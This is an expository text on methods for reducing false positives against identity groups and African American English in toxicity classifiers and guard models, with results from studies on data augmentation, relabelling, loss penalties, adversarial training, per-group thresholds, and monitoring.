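If "gay" appears mostly in insults in a classifier's training data, the data needs more harmless examples of the word. Dixon and colleagues took such examples from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5% were. For each term that was overrepresented in toxic comments, they added enough examples to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the dataset average. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. They added only 4,620 examples to 127,820 comments. The published word frequencies suggest that about two thirds of these were needed for "gay" alone.

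The researchers trained the model ten times on each version of the data, including a control version with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. The first two rows below show the sum of the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate.

| | Original data | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Gaps in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
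| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

These sums are too large for one model and about 50 terms, so they probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 points after it. That is a good improvement for 4% more data and almost no loss on ordinary comments, but about 70% of the inequality remained. The test sentences were simple templates, and the method helps only with terms that somebody thinks to include. Dixon and colleagues say that words with many uses, such as "white" and "black", are a problem for future work.

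An early version of OpenAI's moderation service classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI wrote their own training examples. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. They wanted to teach the model that neither an insult nor an identity term is enough by itself to make a text hateful.

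OpenAI measured the effect of adding synthetic examples with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a model ranks every hateful text above every harmless one. On real traffic, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding another 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic helped much more, raising it to 0.843. The synthetic examples also lowered the score for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. When OpenAI tried a much larger batch of machine-written examples with unchecked labels, the model got worse.

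None of these figures measures how often the service blocked harmless text about each group. In the template that Markov and colleagues print, real groups appear only in the hateful versions. A model must also be trained on harmless sentences about the same groups, or it may continue to associate "Latino" with hate. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still give higher hate scores to text with "gay" and higher sexual scores to text with "her". Later audits still found errors, even on template sentences.

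To find the words its model relied on, one team deleted words from training texts for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This shrank the average text from 722 characters to 16. The team judged about 97% of the shortened texts truly unsafe, partly by checking them against other companies' filters. That check is weak for identity terms, because the other filters may overreact to the same words.

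*Disarming Strategic Text* describes a more automated way to make contrasting examples. The system uses agreement among several language models to identify which words in a text break the policy, then rewrites those words so that the text complies. It keeps only the rewrites that change the verdict. The method targets users who evade filters, but it could also suit identity terms, because the harmful and harmless versions can mention the same group.

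### Better labels

Harmless examples don't help much if annotators label them as toxic. Sap and colleagues had shown that annotators judge tweets in African American English (AAE) more mildly when they know the tweets are in that dialect, but they didn't train a filter on the milder labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried something similar in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They took AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic and used GPT-3 to rewrite them in standard English. If a classifier rated the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless.

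The correction changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the corrected data wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. Its F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but part of that loss may not be real, because the test labels still contained the old bias.

Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the corrections and agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 tweets lost a toxic label they should have kept. GPT-3 also tended to tone down the language. It turned "That [n-word] needs anger management" into "That guy needs anger management", so the experiment changed the treatment of slurs and swear words as well as dialect. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in real products, since GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

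Neither study trained a filter on labels from AAE speakers, so the size of that benefit is unknown. The cost is easier to estimate. Chance and colleagues paid community members $45 to answer seven questions about each of 100 texts. At that rate, five new opinions on each of the 24,783 tweets in the 2017 hate speech dataset would cost about $56,000, which is little for a large company. The developer would still have to decide what to do when the annotators disagree, as they often did about reclaimed slurs.

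### Penalizing identity words in training

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what the classifier learns from it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty for relying on 25 identity words:

loss = ordinary training loss + α × (sum of the squared importance of each identity word)

A word's importance is how much the hate score drops when the word is hidden, averaged over many versions of the surrounding text. If "gay" raises the score by 2 on average, the penalty is 0.4 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 1. The model can avoid the penalty and still detect "I hate gay people" by giving more weight to "hate".

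The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained identity words and that they assumed were harmless. For comparison, they also deleted the identity words. The last column is calculated from their published averages.

| Method | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged |
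|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 22% | 33% | 9% |
| Deleting identity words | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 17% | 31% | 9% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 10% | 31% | 12% |

Deleting the words more than halved the false alarms on news, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. The strong penalty reduced those false alarms just as much without increasing the amount of missed hate speech, but it caused the classifier to wrongly flag more of the harmless Gab posts. The weak penalty helped less but had no visible drawback. The share of missed posts varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences in that column are not very informative.

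Kennedy and colleagues repeated the test with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The strong penalty lowered the share of news articles wrongly flagged from about 8% to 5%, and the share of missed hate speech stayed at 46%.

### Removing signals of dialect

Dialect is harder to penalize because it isn't a short list of words. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training, in which two networks read the same internal summary of a tweet. One predicts whether the tweet is toxic, and the other predicts whether it is in AAE. The system adjusts the summary to keep the toxicity prediction accurate while reducing the dialect prediction to a coin toss:

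loss = α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the dialect prediction from 50%)

Training with α at 0.05 put most of the weight on hiding the dialect. On the Founta data, the share of harmless African American English tweets flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. The researchers don't report this rate for other tweets, so the gap between dialects may have narrowed by less than three points.

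On the 2017 data, the share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged as offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. This is a difference of only about two tweets, because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test as toxic, which left 49 harmless ones. The result still shows the limits of the method, because a model can hardly learn to separate AAE from toxicity when almost every AAE example is labelled toxic. With longer training, accuracy at detecting abuse dropped sharply before the dialect signal was gone.

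Zhou and colleagues compared relabelling with several automatic repairs. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that is given only the dialect, so that the classifier is less likely to learn what dialect alone can predict. Another keeps only the hardest third of the training examples, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy ones. The last three columns cover a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

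| Method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest third of the data did almost as well as relabelling overall, but it increased the ratio of flags for African American authors to flags for white authors. Flags fell for both groups, but proportionally more for white authors. Relabelling was the only repair that clearly helped on both tests, though African American authors still received about 1.5 times as many flags as white authors. An automatic method can't detect that a label is biased, so it can weaken a link between AAE and toxicity but not correct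 the judgement that created it.

Reducing the bias against swear words hurt overall performance more. A second model given only the swear words cut the false positive rate for tweets containing them from 65% to 44%, but overall F1 fell from 92 to 86 because many swear words do signal abuse in these data, and the classifier had lost that evidence.

Developers can also adjust a language model after training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this with activation steering. The researchers compared the model's internal state on AAE tweets and their standard English versions, averaged the differences, and added a multiple of the average to that state as the model ran. This shifted the model towards AAE continuations about twice as much as the best alternative they tried, and largely preserved its fluency in standard English. The experiment measured how models continue a text,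 so it remains unknown whether steering would stop a guard model from blocking AAE. Developers could instead translate AAE into standard English before it reaches the model, but the researchers object that this erases the dialect without removing the bias.

### Written policies and reasoning

If a guard model takes a written policy, a developer can test a repair in an afternoon by adding a line that allows people to describe their own identity, then running the same texts again. Chance and Chang note that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose criteria are the hardest to see, are also the hardest to correct this way. A new policy can also lower the scores of both harmless and hateful text, as happened with ShieldGemma.

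Models that reason before answering should apply a policy more carefully, but there is little evidence on whether they do so for identity-related text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes a test in which the model judges a text under several policies at once and must get every one right. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 47%.

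The report doesn't give false positive rates for any identity group. Its fairness test, BBQ, checks whether a chatbot relies on stereotypes when answering questions, not whether a filter blocks harmless text. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare guard models with and without reasoning on harmless text about identity groups. The nearest evidence is discouraging. GPT-5-mini labelled texts for Becker and colleagues, and when it confused hateful and harmless text, it mostly labelled harmless text as hateful.

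Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks, so early users may see more over-blocking than later ones.

### Quoting an insult and using it

A policy can also distinguish repeating an insult to discuss it from insulting someone, which philosophers call the use-mention distinction. Gligorić and colleagues tested this distinction on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. Such replies often repeat the claim, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

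| Filter | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The hate speech test was small. Its percentages fit a set of 90 replies, so GPT-4's 9% would be eight replies. The researchers also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful claim. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misread as use and 5% of those it had read correctly. This suggests that confusing mention with use causes some of the wrongful blocks, though some texts may be harder for both tasks. Prompts that explained the distinction significantly reduced the errors. The study tested hateful claims more than slurs, so it doesn't show how well the same prompts would work for a museum caption that quotes the n-word.

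Even a good policy may not take effect in every part of a product. Boicel (2024) reported informal tests of GPT-4, begun in September 2023, in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*. Typing a quotation from a Malcolm X speech that contained the n-word produced only a content warning, while uploading a screenshot of the same quotation produced an explanation.

### Thresholds for each group

A company can change its filter's threshold, the score at which a text is blocked, without retraining the filter, and it can set a different threshold for texts about each group. Perspective's first version usually scored harmful sentences containing "homosexual" above harmless ones, but it scored the harmless ones too high. A higher threshold for sentences containing the word could have fixed most of those errors. Changing the threshold wouldn't help a filter that can't reliably score harmful texts above harmless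 ones, such as Google's service on statements about Jews.

Separate thresholds for each group can't equalize every error rate. In the invented example used earlier to compare fairness measures, a threshold of 0.7 for texts about gay people and 0.5 for texts about deaf people would let through 30% of the attacks on each group. But the filter would block 8% of the harmless texts about gay people and 20% of those about deaf people.

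Separate thresholds for each group are also hard to apply, because the filter has to decide which group a text is about, and a post by a deaf gay man about his own life falls under two thresholds. A harasser could get the more lenient threshold by adding the right identity term to an insult. Many people also object in principle to treating the same score differently depending on the group. A defender can reply that a single threshold already gives groups different error rates, and that the same score doesn't mean the same thing for each group. That reply is persuasive if the developer has measured the difference on real text, but much less so if the thresholds are guesses.

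### Appeals and monitoring

Appeals can correct mistakes that testing missed, but they are slow. Boicel describes an Instagram post that showed slurs used against LGBTQ Arabs. Meta removed the post, although the person who posted it hadn't meant to incite hatred. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, overturned the removal. The dispute lasted about a year and was one of more than a million cases that users had submitted to the board.

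Users can appeal only the blocks they know about, which excludes pages filtered out of training data and Copilot suggestions that never appeared. People who appeal aren't a random sample of users, so a low number of appeals from one group is poor evidence that the filter treats that group well.

Companies therefore need to monitor error rates themselves. For each group, they can track the speech suppression ratio that Proebsting and colleagues use. This requires reviewers to read a sample of all texts, because the blocked ones alone don't show how many harmless texts passed. Boicel also wants vendors to announce changes in advance. Otherwise a customer may keep using a threshold that suited an earlier version of the model.

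Missed abuse is harder to monitor because it is rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of sampled prompts, so finding 100 of them by random sampling would take nearly 600,000 prompts. OpenAI instead chose many of its samples from texts to which its model gave high or borderline scores. In one experiment, this raised the share of samples with hateful content from 0.17% to 3.09%. The method also finds harmless texts that the filter wrongly scores high, which are useful training examples. But it rarely finds abuse that the current filter scores near zero, so a company still needs some random samples.

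### What fewer false positives cost

A filter that gets better at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text can reduce both kinds of error. GPT-4 did better than Perspective on both measures in the counterspeech test. Among the 21 chatbots that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, those that refused fewer harmless requests didn't generally give more harmful answers. A repair has a downside when it removes evidence the filter needs, as when Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on swear words.

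How much harm a repair does depends on where a company uses it. In Kennedy and colleagues' test, deleting identity words reduced wrongful flags by 12 percentage points and increased missed hate by 6.75 points. A forum for gay parents might receive 100,000 comments mentioning gay people, 1% of them hateful. If the test's figures held there, the repair would free about 11,900 harmless comments and let through about 68 more hateful ones, or roughly 175 harmless comments for each hateful one. On a website with the same number of such comments, 28% of them hateful, it would free about 8,600 and let through about 1,900 more hateful ones, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. The first trade-off looks excellent, but many gay users would refuse the second because they would be the targets of the additional hateful comments.

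A company can improve this trade-off by paying people to judge the doubtful cases. In the same invented example, a threshold of 0.7 lets through 30% of the attacks on gay people and 60% of those on deaf people. If reviewers also read every text that scored 0.6 and judged it correctly, those shares would fall to 15% and 30% without blocking any more harmless texts. The reviewers would read 245 of the 2,200 texts, or 11%. Reviewing that share would be a huge amount of work on a service that handles millions of texts a day, and real reviewers would make mistakes, particularly about reclaimed slurs.
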